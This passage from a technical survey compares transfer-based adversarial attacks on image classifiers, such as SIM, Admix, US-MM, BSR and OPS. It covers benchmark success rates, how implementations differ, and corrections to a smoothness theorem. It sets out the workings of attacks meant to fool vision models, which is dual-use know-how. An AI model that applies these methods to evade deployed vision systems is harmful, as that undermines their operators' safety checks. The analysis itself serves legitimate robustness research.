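The random brightness factor lies between 1/16 and 1, the same range that SIM's five scales span. RT-MI-FGSM can therefore be seen as a randomised version of SIM that needs less computation, because it uses one copy per step instead of five. SIM uses dark copies more often, however. Three of its five copies have a quarter of the original brightness or less, whereas a factor drawn uniformly from the range is that low only one time in five.

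In their January 2021 preprint, Yang and colleagues do not cite SIM or compare their attack with it, although they used SIM a month later in their cropping attack. The comparison would have been the most relevant test of their claim to outperform other augmentation attacks.

As a partial substitute, the table shows published success rates on the three ensemble-adversarially trained models for attacks computed on Inception-v3. The labels ens3 and ens4 mark the two defended versions of Inception-v3. SI-NI-DIM combines SIM and DIM with Nesterov momentum, while SI-DIM uses ordinary momentum.

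| Attack | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-NI-DIM, from Lin and colleagues | 36.9 | 34.6 | 20.2 | 30.6 | 50 |
| RT-DIM, from Yang and colleagues | 38.9 | 35.5 | 19.0 | 31.1 | 10 |
| SI-DIM, from Wang, He and colleagues | 48.0 | 45.1 | 24.9 | 39.3 | 50 |

In the first two rows, random brightness appears to match SIM with a fifth of the gradient evaluations. But the groups used different images and optimisers, and the differences are only 9 to 20 images in 1,000.

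This close match means little, as the third row shows. Wang, He and colleagues also combined SIM with DIM and used the images that Lin and colleagues had provided, yet their average is almost nine points higher than Lin and colleagues' average. Their result is the closer comparison for RT-DIM because both attacks use ordinary momentum, and RT-DIM is about eight points behind it. This comparison is still only suggestive, because the images and numbers of evaluations differ. A fair test would run both attacks on the same images and also give random brightness five copies per step.

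In the random brightness experiments, adding dimming to DIM brought little or no gain on ordinary targets when the surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 or ResNet-101. Wang, He and colleagues found that adding SIM to DIM raised the averages for these two surrogates from 64.1% to 85.3% and from 71.8% to 85.1%, so dimming and resizing can work well together on both. This contrast fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion that their combination made the input too random, since SIM averages over five copies.

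SIM also works well when attacks are computed on several surrogates. Wang, He and colleagues computed SI-DIM attacks on the four ordinary networks together, and these fooled the three defended models 79.9% of the time on average. RT-DIM's best result was 72.1%, with two defended networks among its six surrogates.

### How much the dark copies count

SIM averages the gradients before normalising them, and this affects how much each copy contributes. Let h_i be the surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels of copy i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the undimmed image is h_i divided by 2^i, so the average is

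$$\bar d^{(t)} = \frac{1}{5}\left(h_0 + \frac{h_1}{2} + \frac{h_2}{4} + \frac{h_3}{8} + \frac{h_4}{16}\right)$$

If all the h_i are about the same size, the undimmed copy contributes 52% of the total and the darkest copy 3%. Random brightness has no such weighting, because its brightness factor cancels.

These are only the explicit weights. The surrogate's gradients may be larger at dark copies, and if the loss were the same at every brightness, the increase would exactly offset the division.

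Implementations of SIM weight the dimmed copies differently. The version in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, adapted from code released with the original paper, differentiates with respect to the undimmed image, adds up the five gradients and then normalises. This matches the formula, so darker copies get smaller weights. The version in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.si_ni_fgsm*, part of another attack library, differentiates with respect to each dimmed copy, which removes the division by 2^i and gives all copies the same explicit weight.

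The choice of weights can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the surrogate's gradient for one pixel is 4 at the undimmed copy and −3 at each of the other four. With the weights in the formula, the sum is 4 − 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.375 − 0.1875, or about 1.2, so the first step raises the pixel's value. With equal weights, the sum is 4 − 12 = −8, so the first step lowers it.

The default settings are also misleading. In thu-ml's program, *scale_factor* sets the number of copies and defaults to 1, so the attack uses only the undimmed image. The program also divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which makes the Nesterov jump too small to matter. With its default settings, the program therefore runs what is in practice plain MI-FGSM. The defaults in adversarial-attacks-pytorch include five copies, but with a budget of 8 instead of the usual 16.

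### Admix: adding a faint second picture

Stronger attacks later built on SIM. Wang, He and colleagues noted that earlier augmentations all worked on a single picture, and looked for a way to use other pictures as well. Mixup, a training augmentation, blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion. Used directly in an attack on Inception-v3, it raised transfer success on Inception-v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2% and cut white-box success from 100% to 71.8%.

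Their own method, Admix, keeps the attacked picture dominant and leaves its label unchanged. Each copy has the form

$$\tilde x = \gamma\,(x + \eta\, x')$$

where x' is a random picture from another category, η is 0.2 and γ takes SIM's five values from 1 to 1/16. A pixel of 200 combined with a pixel of 100 from the other picture becomes 220 at full brightness and 110 at half. Each step uses three added pictures at five brightness levels, which makes 15 copies, or 150 gradient evaluations over ten steps. Setting η to 0 gives SIM.

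With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Admix had an average success rate of 79.6% on the ordinary targets, compared with 66.5% for SIM, and 32.5% on the defended ones, compared with 26.8%. Both attacks had 100% white-box success. When both also used DIM, Admix's advantage on the ordinary targets shrank from 13.1 points to 6.4.

Admix used three times as many gradient evaluations as SIM, so the comparison does not by itself show that the added pictures are responsible. Repeating SIM's five copies would not be a useful control, because the copies are always the same and would give the same gradients. Wang, He and colleagues ran a better control, using the same procedure as Admix but with CutMix, which pastes a patch from another picture over part of the image. CutMix transferred better than SIM to ordinary models but worse to defended ones, and Admix clearly beat both. Neither the extra evaluations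 alone nor the mere presence of another picture is therefore likely to explain Admix's success.

Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the faint picture moves the copy towards a decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another, and that gradients taken there point in a better direction. The CutMix result is consistent with this but does not test it directly, since they did not measure how close the copies were to a boundary. Wang and Yin (2023) argue in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* that adversarial images transfer better where the boundaries of several categories meet. They add that Admix tends to move images there, but that keeping the added picture faint limits the effect.

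### Replacing the halving scales

Halving the brightness repeatedly soon produces pictures that are almost black. On the 0 to 255 scale, white would become 8 in a sixth copy and 0.5 in a tenth. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023) found in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* that SIM's average transfer from Inception-v3 to five other networks began to fall once it used more than five copies, and they attribute the fall to the nearly black pictures.

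The weights in SIM's formula make this explanation incomplete. However many copies follow the fifth, their combined explicit weight is less than 1/16 of the undimmed copy's. They could do much harm only if their gradients were unusually large or if the program weighted every copy equally. The pseudocode for Wang, Ying and colleagues' own attack weights copies equally because it takes the gradient with respect to each changed copy. If they programmed SIM the same way, the implementation may partly explain its decline.

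Their remedy spaces the brightness factors evenly between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. With m copies, the factor for copy i, counting from 0, is

$$L + i \cdot \frac{H - L}{m - 1}$$

They set L to 0.1 and H to 0.75, so five copies have factors of 0.1, 0.2625, 0.425, 0.5875 and 0.75. Adding only a lower limit to the halving scheme would not have been enough, because with many copies, most would have factors just above the limit and give similar gradients.

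Transfer peaked clearly at a lower limit of 0.1. It varied little for upper limits between 0.5 and 1, but was lower at 1, the only setting that includes the undimmed image. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that RT-MI-FGSM transfers better the more often it dims the image. SIM always includes the undimmed image and gives it the largest explicit weight.

With up to five copies, uniform scaling and SIM performed about equally well. Beyond five, uniform scaling kept improving while SIM declined. Uniform scaling therefore helps mainly by making use of more gradient evaluations, rather than by choosing five better brightness levels.

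The full attack, US-MM, also mixes in the second picture differently. Admix adds to pixel values, so it can only brighten the picture before dimming it, and the second picture can dominate dark areas. A pixel of 10 combined with one of 250 becomes 60, most of which comes from the second picture. US-MM multiplies each pixel by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that depends on the matching pixel of the second picture. In this example the factor is about 1.48, so the pixel becomes about 14.8.

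Wang, Ying and colleagues report that, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average transfer to five ordinary networks was 91.8% for US-MM and 80.0% for Admix, each using 15 copies per step. SIM, with five copies, averaged 66.8%. US-MM used only five brightness levels, and uniform scaling and SIM perform about equally with that many, so most of US-MM's lead over Admix probably comes from the multiplication. Combining the multiplication with SIM's original scales also beat Admix by a wide margin.

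Wang, Ying and colleagues' results call for some caution because the team chose its settings by measuring success on the same five targets and tested no defended models. Their DIM baseline reached only 39.1% on Inception-v4, far below the 64.3% in Wang, He and colleagues' earlier tests, although the two papers' figures for SIM and Admix on that network are within about two points of each other. The ranking still held in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, where SIM averaged 43.5% (about two points below DIM), Admix 53.0% and US-MM 60.9% over the twelve models other than the surrogate.

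## Which augmentations raise transfer most

Yun and colleagues compared 46 ways to change an image before computing its gradient, in seven categories. The techniques include colour changes, blurring and artificial fog. They were chosen from a survey and two software libraries, drawing on the training of ordinary classifiers, where augmentation has a longer history. Brightness is on the list only as part of colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together. Its brightness factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so no copy gets as dark as the three darkest of SIM's five copies.

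### One addition at a time

Yun and colleagues picked ten augmentations to represent the categories. None was competitive alone, so they added each one to the attack that combines DIM, SIM and the translation-invariant method. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that transferred successfully from Inception-v3 to eleven other ImageNet models.

| Added to resizing, scaling and translation | Average transfer |
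|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.0 |
| Colour jitter | 85.9 |
| Random erasing (a rectangle of random pixels) | 84.9 |
| Swapping the green and blue channels | 84.8 |
| CutOut (a blank rectangle) | 84.1 |
| Fancy PCA (another colour change) | 83.5 |
| AutoAugment (a trained network picks the change) | 82.9 |
| Nothing | 81.8 |
| Sharpening | 80.1 |
| Style transfer (in the style of a Picasso self-portrait) | 73.5 |
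| CutMix | 54.0 |

All four colour changes raised transfer, and two of them raised it most. The greyscale attack averages over ten copies per step instead of five, but the extra copies probably don't explain its gain. Yun and colleagues found that more copies barely improved the existing attacks, and sharpening, style transfer and CutMix made the attack worse even though they presumably also added copies.

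Variance tuning reached 88.8% when added to the same three methods, higher than any of the ten augmentations. But greyscale came within two percentage points of that with less than a tenth of the gradient evaluations.

The collapse with CutMix is surprising because CutMix had beaten SIM on ordinary models in the Admix experiments. In Yun and colleagues' version, the pasted patch can cover up to half the picture. This may hide too much of the object, but they do not test this explanation.

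### Searching for combinations

To find out whether adding more augmentations keeps helping, Yun and colleagues first tested all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of seven components: greyscale, CutOut, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix, and the original three-method attack as a single unit. They measured how well each combination transferred from Inception-v3, then compared all 448 pairs of combinations that differed in a single component.

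Adding a component increased transfer or left it unchanged, except that style transfer and sharpening sometimes reduced it. The best combination contained every component except style transfer. It included sharpening, even though sharpening weakened the attack when it was the only component added, so an augmentation's effect depends on which others are used with it.

Testing every combination of the 46 augmentations, Admix and the three-method unit would have required 2⁴⁸ attacks, or about 281 trillion, so Yun and colleagues used a genetic search instead.

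1. Create 20 random combinations, including each augmentation with a probability of 55%.
2. Measure how well each combination transfers.
3. Select combinations at random for the next round, giving better ones a higher chance.
4. With a probability of 60%, cross a selected combination with another. The result keeps what both contain, leaves out what neither contains and decides the rest at random.
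5. Add or remove individual augmentations with a probability of 10%, then measure again.

In a first test on the 128 known combinations, two rounds with 20 combinations were enough to find one whose transfer rate was more than 99% of the best combination's. The same settings on the full set produced a combination of 33 components.

That list is weak evidence about any single augmentation. It includes CutMix and style transfer, the two worst additions in the earlier test, and leaves out greyscale, the best. With these settings, the search tests only a few dozen of the 281 trillion possible combinations, and even a random starting combination contains about 26 of the 48 components. The result supports using a large and varied mixture more strongly than it supports choosing these particular 33 components.

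Averaged over all surrogates, the mixture fooled ordinary targets 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the winner of the exhaustive search, 86.2% for the greyscale attack and 82.1% for the three original methods. The differences are larger at small perturbation budgets. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the 33 components raised average transfer from 90.0% to 98.5% at a budget of 24, and from 59.8% to 77.8% at a budget of 8. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the search selected for success on the same target models used in the final results.

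### Colour against geometry

Yuan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about colour. Their system chose four changes for each picture from a list of twenty. They write that geometric changes improve transfer more than colour changes do, and that "Scale" is the most effective operation.

Scale divides pixel values by up to 16, which dims the image without changing its size. Yuan and colleagues list it among the colour operations, separately from resizing. It is the most favoured operation in their study, even though the results otherwise favour geometric operations.

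The rest of the ranking favours geometric changes. After Scale, the system most often chose horizontal and vertical shifts and shears (which slant the picture), followed by cropping and resizing. The first ordinary colour change, saturation, came tenth, and the milder "Brightness" operation thirteenth. The one clear exception is "Reshape", which stretches, slants and shifts the picture all at once. It came seventeenth, perhaps because its wide ranges distort the picture too much.

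The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested augmentations under different conditions. Yun and colleagues' ten representative augmentations include no purely geometric change, and they added each one to an attack that already resized the image and used the translation-invariant method. Their ranking therefore shows which augmentations help most when the attack already includes some geometric changes. In Yuan and colleagues' study, all twenty operations were candidates for the same four places.

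Evidence from targeted attacks favors geometric augmentations. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) reports that affine changes, such as shifts, shears and rotations, improved an attack on a ResNet-50 by nearly 50%, even though the attack already used DIM and the translation-invariant method. The paper's search kept only shears, shifts, rotation and flipping.

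Neither study settles whether black is the best colour to fade towards. SIM's copies lie on a straight line between the picture and a black image. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) introduces an attack, PAM, that also uses lines to other plain colours. If b is an image of one colour and r is a number between 0 and 1, a copy on such a line is

$$r\,x + (1-r)\,b$$

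Mixing an image with a solid colour b dims it if b is black. If b is medium grey, mixing lowers the contrast, just as scaling down pixel values stored from −1 to 1 does. PAM lets each colour channel of b be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3³ = 27 colours. It ranks them by how well the resulting attacks transfer on a development set, then combines the gradients from the best few.

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, PAM, which fades images towards several colours, averaged 55.8%, and SIM, which only dims them, averaged 47.9%. Using several colours may therefore help, but PAM also trains a network to choose how far to fade each image, which may explain part of the difference.

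### Changing frequencies

Brightness scaling multiplies the whole picture by one number, while the spectrum simulation method (SSM) multiplies different levels of detail by different numbers. SSM uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture, each with a coefficient that gives its strength.

At each step, SSM adds Gaussian noise to the picture, transforms it, changes the coefficients at random, and transforms the result back into pixels. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the change to the coefficients as random masking. The surrogate receives the altered picture, and the gradient passes back through both transforms to the original pixels.

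For example, two neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 60 have an average of 80, and each differs from it by 20. Multiplying the average by 0.9 and the difference by 1.5 gives 72 and 30, so the pixels become 102 and 42. The pair is slightly darker but has more contrast. Dimming by half would multiply both the average and the difference by 0.5, so the pixels would become 50 and 30.

Random brightness is a special case of SSM because the transform is linear: it scales every coefficient by the same factor and adds no noise. SSM can strengthen or weaken each level of detail independently, so it can produce far more distinct copies. It averaged 68.7% in the 2026 benchmark, about 21 points more than SIM.

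Mixed-frequency input, a related attack, averaged 67.8%. It adds fine detail from other pictures, much as Admix adds a faint version of the whole picture.

### Shuffling blocks and warping

DIM and the translation-invariant method keep the parts of an image in the same arrangement, while newer attacks move them relative to each other. One of these newer attacks, block shuffle and rotation (BSR), works in four steps.

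1. Cut the current adversarial image into blocks.
2. Rearrange the blocks at random and rotate each one.
3. Compute the gradient on the rearranged picture.
4. Rotate each block of the gradient back and return it to its original position.

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) averages the gradients over several shuffled and rotated copies of the image, because each arrangement gives a rather different gradient. Four blocks can be arranged in 24 ways, even without rotation. If the top-left quarter of the image moves to the bottom right, the attack uses the gradient computed at the bottom right to change the top left.

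Attention heatmaps show which parts of a picture most influence a network's decision, and these parts differ between networks. The shuffling in BSR is meant to make the heatmaps more alike, so that the attack does not depend on the layout that one surrogate relies on. The structure invariant attack is similar, but it leaves the blocks in place and applies a different random change to each. In the benchmark, BSR averaged 74.0% and the structure invariant attack 71.1%.

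An elastic deformation moves some points of an image by small amounts and smoothly stretches the areas between them. The deformation-constrained warping attack (DeCoWA) applies a limited amount of this warping to copies of the image and computes gradients on them. The warping is meant to vary local details, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel, because different networks may rely on different details.

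DeCoWA averaged 74.4%. Unusually, it fooled its surrogate, a ResNet-50, less often (92.6% of images) than it fooled VGG-16 (98.7%), MobileNet-v2 (97.7%) and Inception-v3 (94.2%). The usual sign of overfitting, a higher success rate on the surrogate than on the targets, disappeared for these convolutional networks but remained for vision transformers, which DeCoWA fooled 70.5% of the time on average. Random brightness also reduced white-box success, but it never made an attack more successful on the targets than on the surrogate.

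### Learning which changes to use

Yuan and colleagues' system chooses augmentations for each picture, rather than applying the same kinds to every picture as a fixed recipe does. It encodes four random operations as a list of continuous numbers, then adjusts the numbers by gradient ascent to raise the transfer rate that its trained network predicts. A decoder converts the adjusted numbers back into four operations. The attacker repeats this five times from different random starts to get five augmented copies of the picture per attack step. The search adds little computation because it finishes before the attack begins.

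As a control, Yuan and colleagues picked operations at random from a pool of twelve, which excluded every colour change except Scale. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average transfer to six ordinary networks was 81.5% for a fixed combination of Admix, resizing, scaling and cropping, 86.0% for the random choice and 92.8% for the learned one. Choosing at random from this pool therefore achieved about two-fifths of the learned choice's improvement over the fixed combination. The learned choice was also trained using success rates on ten other networks, an advantage that an ordinary transfer attack lacks, though none of the ten was a test target.

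*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduces L2T, an attack that samples a combination of image transformations at each step and updates the probability of choosing each one as it runs. The combination can therefore differ between images and between early and late steps of the same attack.

Learned augmentations do not always raise transfer more than fixed ones. Yuan and colleagues' system averaged 68.1% in the 2026 benchmark, the same as the diversity ensemble method, which only resizes the image. ATTA, which trains a network to produce the changes most harmful to the perturbation and then includes them in the attack, averaged 40.2%, less than two percentage points above plain MI-FGSM. L2T averaged 76.4%.

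### Random operators with random noise

OPS, the strongest augmentation attack in the benchmark, chooses its changes at random. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the attack and builds on the idea Lin and colleagues used to justify SIM, that a surrogate given changed pictures behaves like a slightly different model. OPS samples many such models around the surrogate in two ways at once.

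At each step, OPS computes the gradient on the unchanged image. It then draws N_e random noise patterns, whose largest permitted size varies from half the perturbation budget to three times the budget, or 8 to 48 brightness levels at the standard setting. For each noisy version, it draws N_p image changes, computes a gradient for each and averages everything. Momentum does the rest. With T steps, the number of gradient evaluations is

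$$T\,(N_p \cdot N_e + 1)$$

The default is five of each, which takes 26 evaluations per step, or 260 over ten steps. Versions with 10 and 30 of each take 1,010 and 9,010 evaluations over ten steps.

OPS draws on a pool of common training augmentations, DIM's resizing, and SIM's pixel scaling, which dims the image. Each operator is a single change or a chain of up to four. Yun and colleagues found that applying many augmentations in series ruined the image, but OPS keeps its chains short and samples each length equally.

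### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran all these attacks on a ResNet-50 with ten steps and a budget of 16. Their published averages, in the second column, cover 13 models: the surrogate, seven ordinary targets and five defences. Leaving out the surrogate lowers each average by 1 to 5 points but does not change the order. The next two columns split the ordinary targets into three convolutional networks and four vision transformers. All rates are in percent.

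| Attack | Published average | Convolutional targets | Vision transformers | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 10 |
| SIM | 47.9 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 50 |
| DIM | 49.6 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 10 |
| PAM | 55.8 | 77.2 | 45.2 | – |
| Admix | 56.6 | 75.1 | 50.6 | 150 |
| US-MM | 63.9 | 85.8 | 59.4 | 150 |
| Yuan and colleagues' learned choice | 68.1 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 50 |
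| SSM (frequency) | 68.7 | 86.1 | 67.8 | – |
| BSR (block shuffling) | 74.0 | 94.4 | 77.1 | – |
| DeCoWA (warping) | 74.4 | 96.9 | 70.5 | – |
| L2T (learned during the attack) | 76.4 | 93.3 | 79.6 | – |
| OPS | 91.2 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 260 to 9,010 |

The numbers of evaluations follow from the attacks' usual settings. A dash means that Wang and colleagues give the attack's number of copies only in their accompanying code.

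Random brightness is not in the benchmark, and SIM, its closest relative, ranks near the bottom. DIM scored higher than SIM with a fifth as many evaluations. This agrees with the ResNet-101 results in the random brightness experiments, where resizing also did better than dimming on ordinary targets. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, SIM beat DIM in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and in those by Wang, He and colleagues. The ranking of dimming and resizing seems to depend on the surrogate, so a benchmark with one surrogate is not enough to establish it.

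The newer attacks gained most on vision transformers. L2T raised MI-FGSM's average there from 22.8% to 79.6%, although the surrogate was a convolutional network. BSR and DeCoWA are almost level overall, but DeCoWA (warping) did slightly better on convolutional targets, while BSR (block shuffling) did better on transformers by more than 6 points.

Attacks can also reach these rates without augmentation. In the same benchmark, the MEF attack averaged 77.5%, more than any augmentation attack except OPS. It searches for adversarial images with high surrogate loss throughout a small neighbourhood of each image.

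### How much of OPS's lead is computation

OPS is 15 points ahead of the next augmentation attack, but its results vary greatly with the number of gradient evaluations. Guo and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 surrogate. At the default setting, OPS averaged 81.1% on seven ordinary targets, compared with 79.0% for L2T and 78.9% for DeCoWA. It reached 88.1% with 1,010 evaluations and 91.3% with 9,010. Most of the large lead therefore appears only when OPS uses many more evaluations than its default version.

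Wang and colleagues do not state which version of OPS they ran, but their results suggest a large one. In their benchmark, OPS beat L2T by 27 points against the transformer ViT. In Guo and colleagues' tests on ViT, the default version beat L2T by 7 points and the largest by 25. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different surrogate models.

Additional evaluations also bring diminishing returns. Against ViT, OPS succeeded on 58.7% of images with 260 evaluations, 71.2% with 1,010, 75.3% with 4,010 and 76.3% with 9,010. For the same number of evaluations, adding noise patterns helped about as much as adding image changes.

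When compute is limited, older attacks work better than OPS. Guo and colleagues plotted success on ViT against running time, and at short running times DIM and the diversity ensemble method both succeeded more often than OPS. Their explanation is that most of the changes OPS samples from work less well than random resizing, and a small sample often leaves resizing out. An attacker who can compute only a few dozen gradients would therefore probably do better with resized copies, while one who can compute thousands gains more from variety.

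### Augmenting the perturbation

A 2026 attack changes the perturbation and leaves the picture itself alone. Mi, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, make 20 copies per step. In each copy, they delete a random 95% of the perturbation's entries and multiply the remaining 5% by 35. If δ is the current perturbation and M a random mask of zeros and ones, a copy is

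$$x + 35\,(M \odot \delta)$$

where the circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication. A pixel value that the attack has raised by 1.6 is either back at its original value in the copy or 56 higher. Averaged over many masks, the perturbation is 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 times its actual size, but each copy contains a different scattered part of it. Mi and colleagues intend this to stop the attack from relying on one complete pattern that suits the surrogate.

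The attack, LPAA, needs a starting perturbation because there is nothing to mask at the first step. A short preliminary attack supplies it. Without the preliminary attack, average transfer from a ResNet-50 to other convolutional networks fell from 87.2% to 64.6%. The main attack takes 200 gradient evaluations, and the preliminary one adds more.

With a ResNet-50 as the source model, LPAA averaged a 78.5% success rate against ten ordinary target models, compared with 69.7% for the structure invariant attack. Mi and colleagues' main results do not include OPS, so it is unknown whether LPAA or OPS transfers better with the same amount of computation.

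Their experiments also test how much the older augmentations can add to a strong modern attack. On the eight targets for which they report both results, LPAA alone averaged 79.4%. Adding the translation-invariant method raised this by about 1 point, DIM by 6, SIM by 9, and Admix, which includes SIM's scales, by 10. Dimming (SIM) is a weak attack on its own, but it helped more here than resizing (DIM). However, the comparison favours SIM and Admix because both normally average over several copies, while DIM uses one.

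## Why augmentation raises transfer

When Lin and colleagues designed SIM, they offered the first explanation for the gains, which was that a surrogate behaves like several surrogates when it receives changed copies of an image. Later researchers argued that augmentation smooths the gradient, or that it leads the attack to wide regions of high loss. All three explanations draw on the comparison with overfitting, but they make different predictions.

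### One surrogate in place of several

Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. It requires a loss-preserving transformation T, meaning that the loss J satisfies J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y) for every image x with label y. Each such transformation turns the surrogate f into a simulated model, f(T(x)).

The argument fails if the change preserves the loss exactly. As with brightness, differentiating both sides of J(T(x)) = J(x) shows that every copy would then give the ordinary gradient, so augmentation would not help.

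A dimmed copy's loss can be almost equal to the original's everywhere and still have a different slope. Suppose that, as one pixel value v changes, the two losses differ by 0.01 sin(10v). The difference never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 0.1. Where the original loss has a slope of 0.05, the copy's slope can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15, so the two gradients may have opposite signs. Lin and colleagues' flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence about how much dimming changes the gradient. The curve is also an average over 1,000 unattacked images, so it could stay flat while the loss rose on some images and fell on others.

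On attacked images, the most useful changes seem to be those that alter the loss. Liu, Peng and colleagues compared the features that networks compute before choosing a label. For each of 1,000 images, they found the 100 others with the most similar features, then measured what fraction of these neighbours stayed the same after a targeted attack without augmentation. On the surrogate, the fraction was 0.10, the level expected by chance. On other networks it was 0.32, so the attack had disturbed their features too, but less thoroughly.

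They then looked for changes to the attacked images that moved the surrogate's features back towards those of the originals. Resizing did this best and over the widest range of strengths. It was also the best single augmentation in full attacks, averaging a targeted success rate of 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for changes of perspective. A good change thus appears to leave the object recognisable while disrupting the perturbation, so the attack has to find a perturbation that survives. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute resizing's advantage to the fact that most vision networks are trained on randomly resized crops, which makes both surrogate and target tolerant of changes in size.

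The simulated models are still closely related. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that the models share one set of weights and differ only in how the network's early layers respond to each copy. Two copies that look different to a person may produce nearly the same response and therefore redundant gradients. In the paper's experiments, raising the number of copies per step from 10 to as many as 101 generally increased success rates, but some attacks gained little.

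Liu, Peng and colleagues measured how much different augmentations raised the surrogate's loss, a common measure of diversity. Within a single method, stronger settings that raised the loss by a larger amount often transferred better. Across methods, the correlation was weak, so the measure can help tune an augmentation's strength but is not a reliable way to choose between augmentations.

### A theorem about smoother gradients

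Yun and colleagues argue that augmentation makes the gradient change more slowly from one image to the next, which should reduce the influence of the surrogate's quirks. They prove this for Gaussian noise. Their bound uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function can change. Let K be this constant for the loss, so that no gradient is longer than K. If φ is the density of noise with standard deviation σ, the average gradient over all noisy copies is

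$$\hat d(x) = \int \nabla J(t)\,\varphi(t-x)\,dt$$

Moving x shifts the bell curve φ but leaves the values ∇J(t) where they are. For a move in the direction of a unit vector u, φ changes at the rate (s/σ²)φ, where s is the component of the noise along u. Since no gradient is longer than K, and the average absolute value of s is σ√(2/π), the average gradient changes at a rate of at most

$$\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}|s| = \frac{K}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{K}{\sigma}$$

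Yun and colleagues print σ² in the denominator of the bound where it should be σ. The error is in the last integral of their proof, where they write −σ in an antiderivative that needs −σ². With the correction, doubling the noise halves the bound instead of quartering it.

A V-shaped loss, whose slope jumps from −K to K at a single point, reaches the corrected bound exactly. The printed bound is therefore false when σ is above 1 and looser than necessary when σ is below 1. Which case applies depends on the units, since the same noise may have a σ of 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale and 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. The main conclusion, that more noise gives a smoother average gradient, still holds.

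Their general theorem has a more serious problem. It covers additive noise with any density g that satisfies

$$\left|\int \nabla g(s)\,ds\right| \le A$$

and concludes that the average gradient changes at a rate of at most K·A. But a smooth density that fades to zero has rising and falling slopes that cancel, so the integral is zero. A could then be zero too, and the theorem would imply that the average gradient never changes at all. The last step of the proof replaces the integral of the absolute slope with the absolute value of the integral, which can only be smaller, although the proof needs something at least as large.

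The absolute value has to go inside the integral:

$$\int |u \cdot \nabla g(s)|\,ds \le A \quad \text{for every unit vector } u$$

For Gaussian noise, this gives A = √(2/π)/σ, which matches the direct calculation. Using the full length of ∇g instead of its component along u would also give a valid bound, but one about 650 times weaker for an image with 268,203 values.

Even the corrected theorem does not apply to brightness. It assumes noise added to the image and spread over many directions, while dimming moves the image along a single line towards black. Suppose the surrogate's loss depends only on the difference between two pixels and has a sharp kink where they are equal. Gaussian noise makes the first pixel brighter in some copies and the second brighter in others, so averaging smooths the kink. Dimming never changes which pixel is brighter, so the kink stays in the same place in every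 copy and averaging does not smooth it.

### What the gradients do in experiments

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that all their augmentations meet the theorem's condition, so they also measured the cosine similarity of successive gradients during attacks on Inception-v3. Cosine similarity is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. An attack that used Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients, followed by their two best combinations. However, it transferred slightly worse than the best combination from their exhaustive search, and they conclude that smoothness may not be the only factor.

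The number of copies complicates this comparison, because averaging over more copies makes successive gradients more similar with any augmentation. If shared signal and independent noise contribute equally to the squared length of each copy's gradient, two averages over m copies have a similarity of about m/(m + 1). This is 0.5 for one copy, 0.83 for five and 0.99 for 165. Both the 33-part mixture and the attack with Gaussian noise use 165 copies.

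Jiang and Chen found that augmentation can make the gradient less repeatable. They compared each method's gradient estimates from two independent trials. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, consistency was 0.974 without augmentation, 0.583 with Admix and 0.278 with block shuffling and rotation. Consistency fell in all 24 combinations of surrogate and method they tested, including those with an ordinary ResNet-50. This shows that an attack can benefit from augmentation even though its individual gradient estimates become noisier. The result is compatible with the theorem, which describes an average over infinitely many copies.

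They tested smoothing more directly with resizing. They first measured how much of a surrogate's gradient stays the same when the image changes by at most one brightness level, and divided that by how much varies to get a signal-to-noise ratio. They then averaged the gradients of 20 resized copies and divided the remaining variance by that of a single ordinary gradient. If this second ratio is below 1, averaging reduced the noise.

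The table combines these measurements with success rates, in percent, against Swin-B, a vision transformer. The surrogates are all ResNet-50s, but they differ in the size of the adversarial changes used in their training, measured on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training budget | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance ratio with resizing | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 1.0 | 0.057 | 41.2 | 54.2 |
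| 0.5 | 68.6 | 3.165 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 62.6 | 1.841 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 1.788 | 78.4 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 1.433 | 62.2 | 51.3 |
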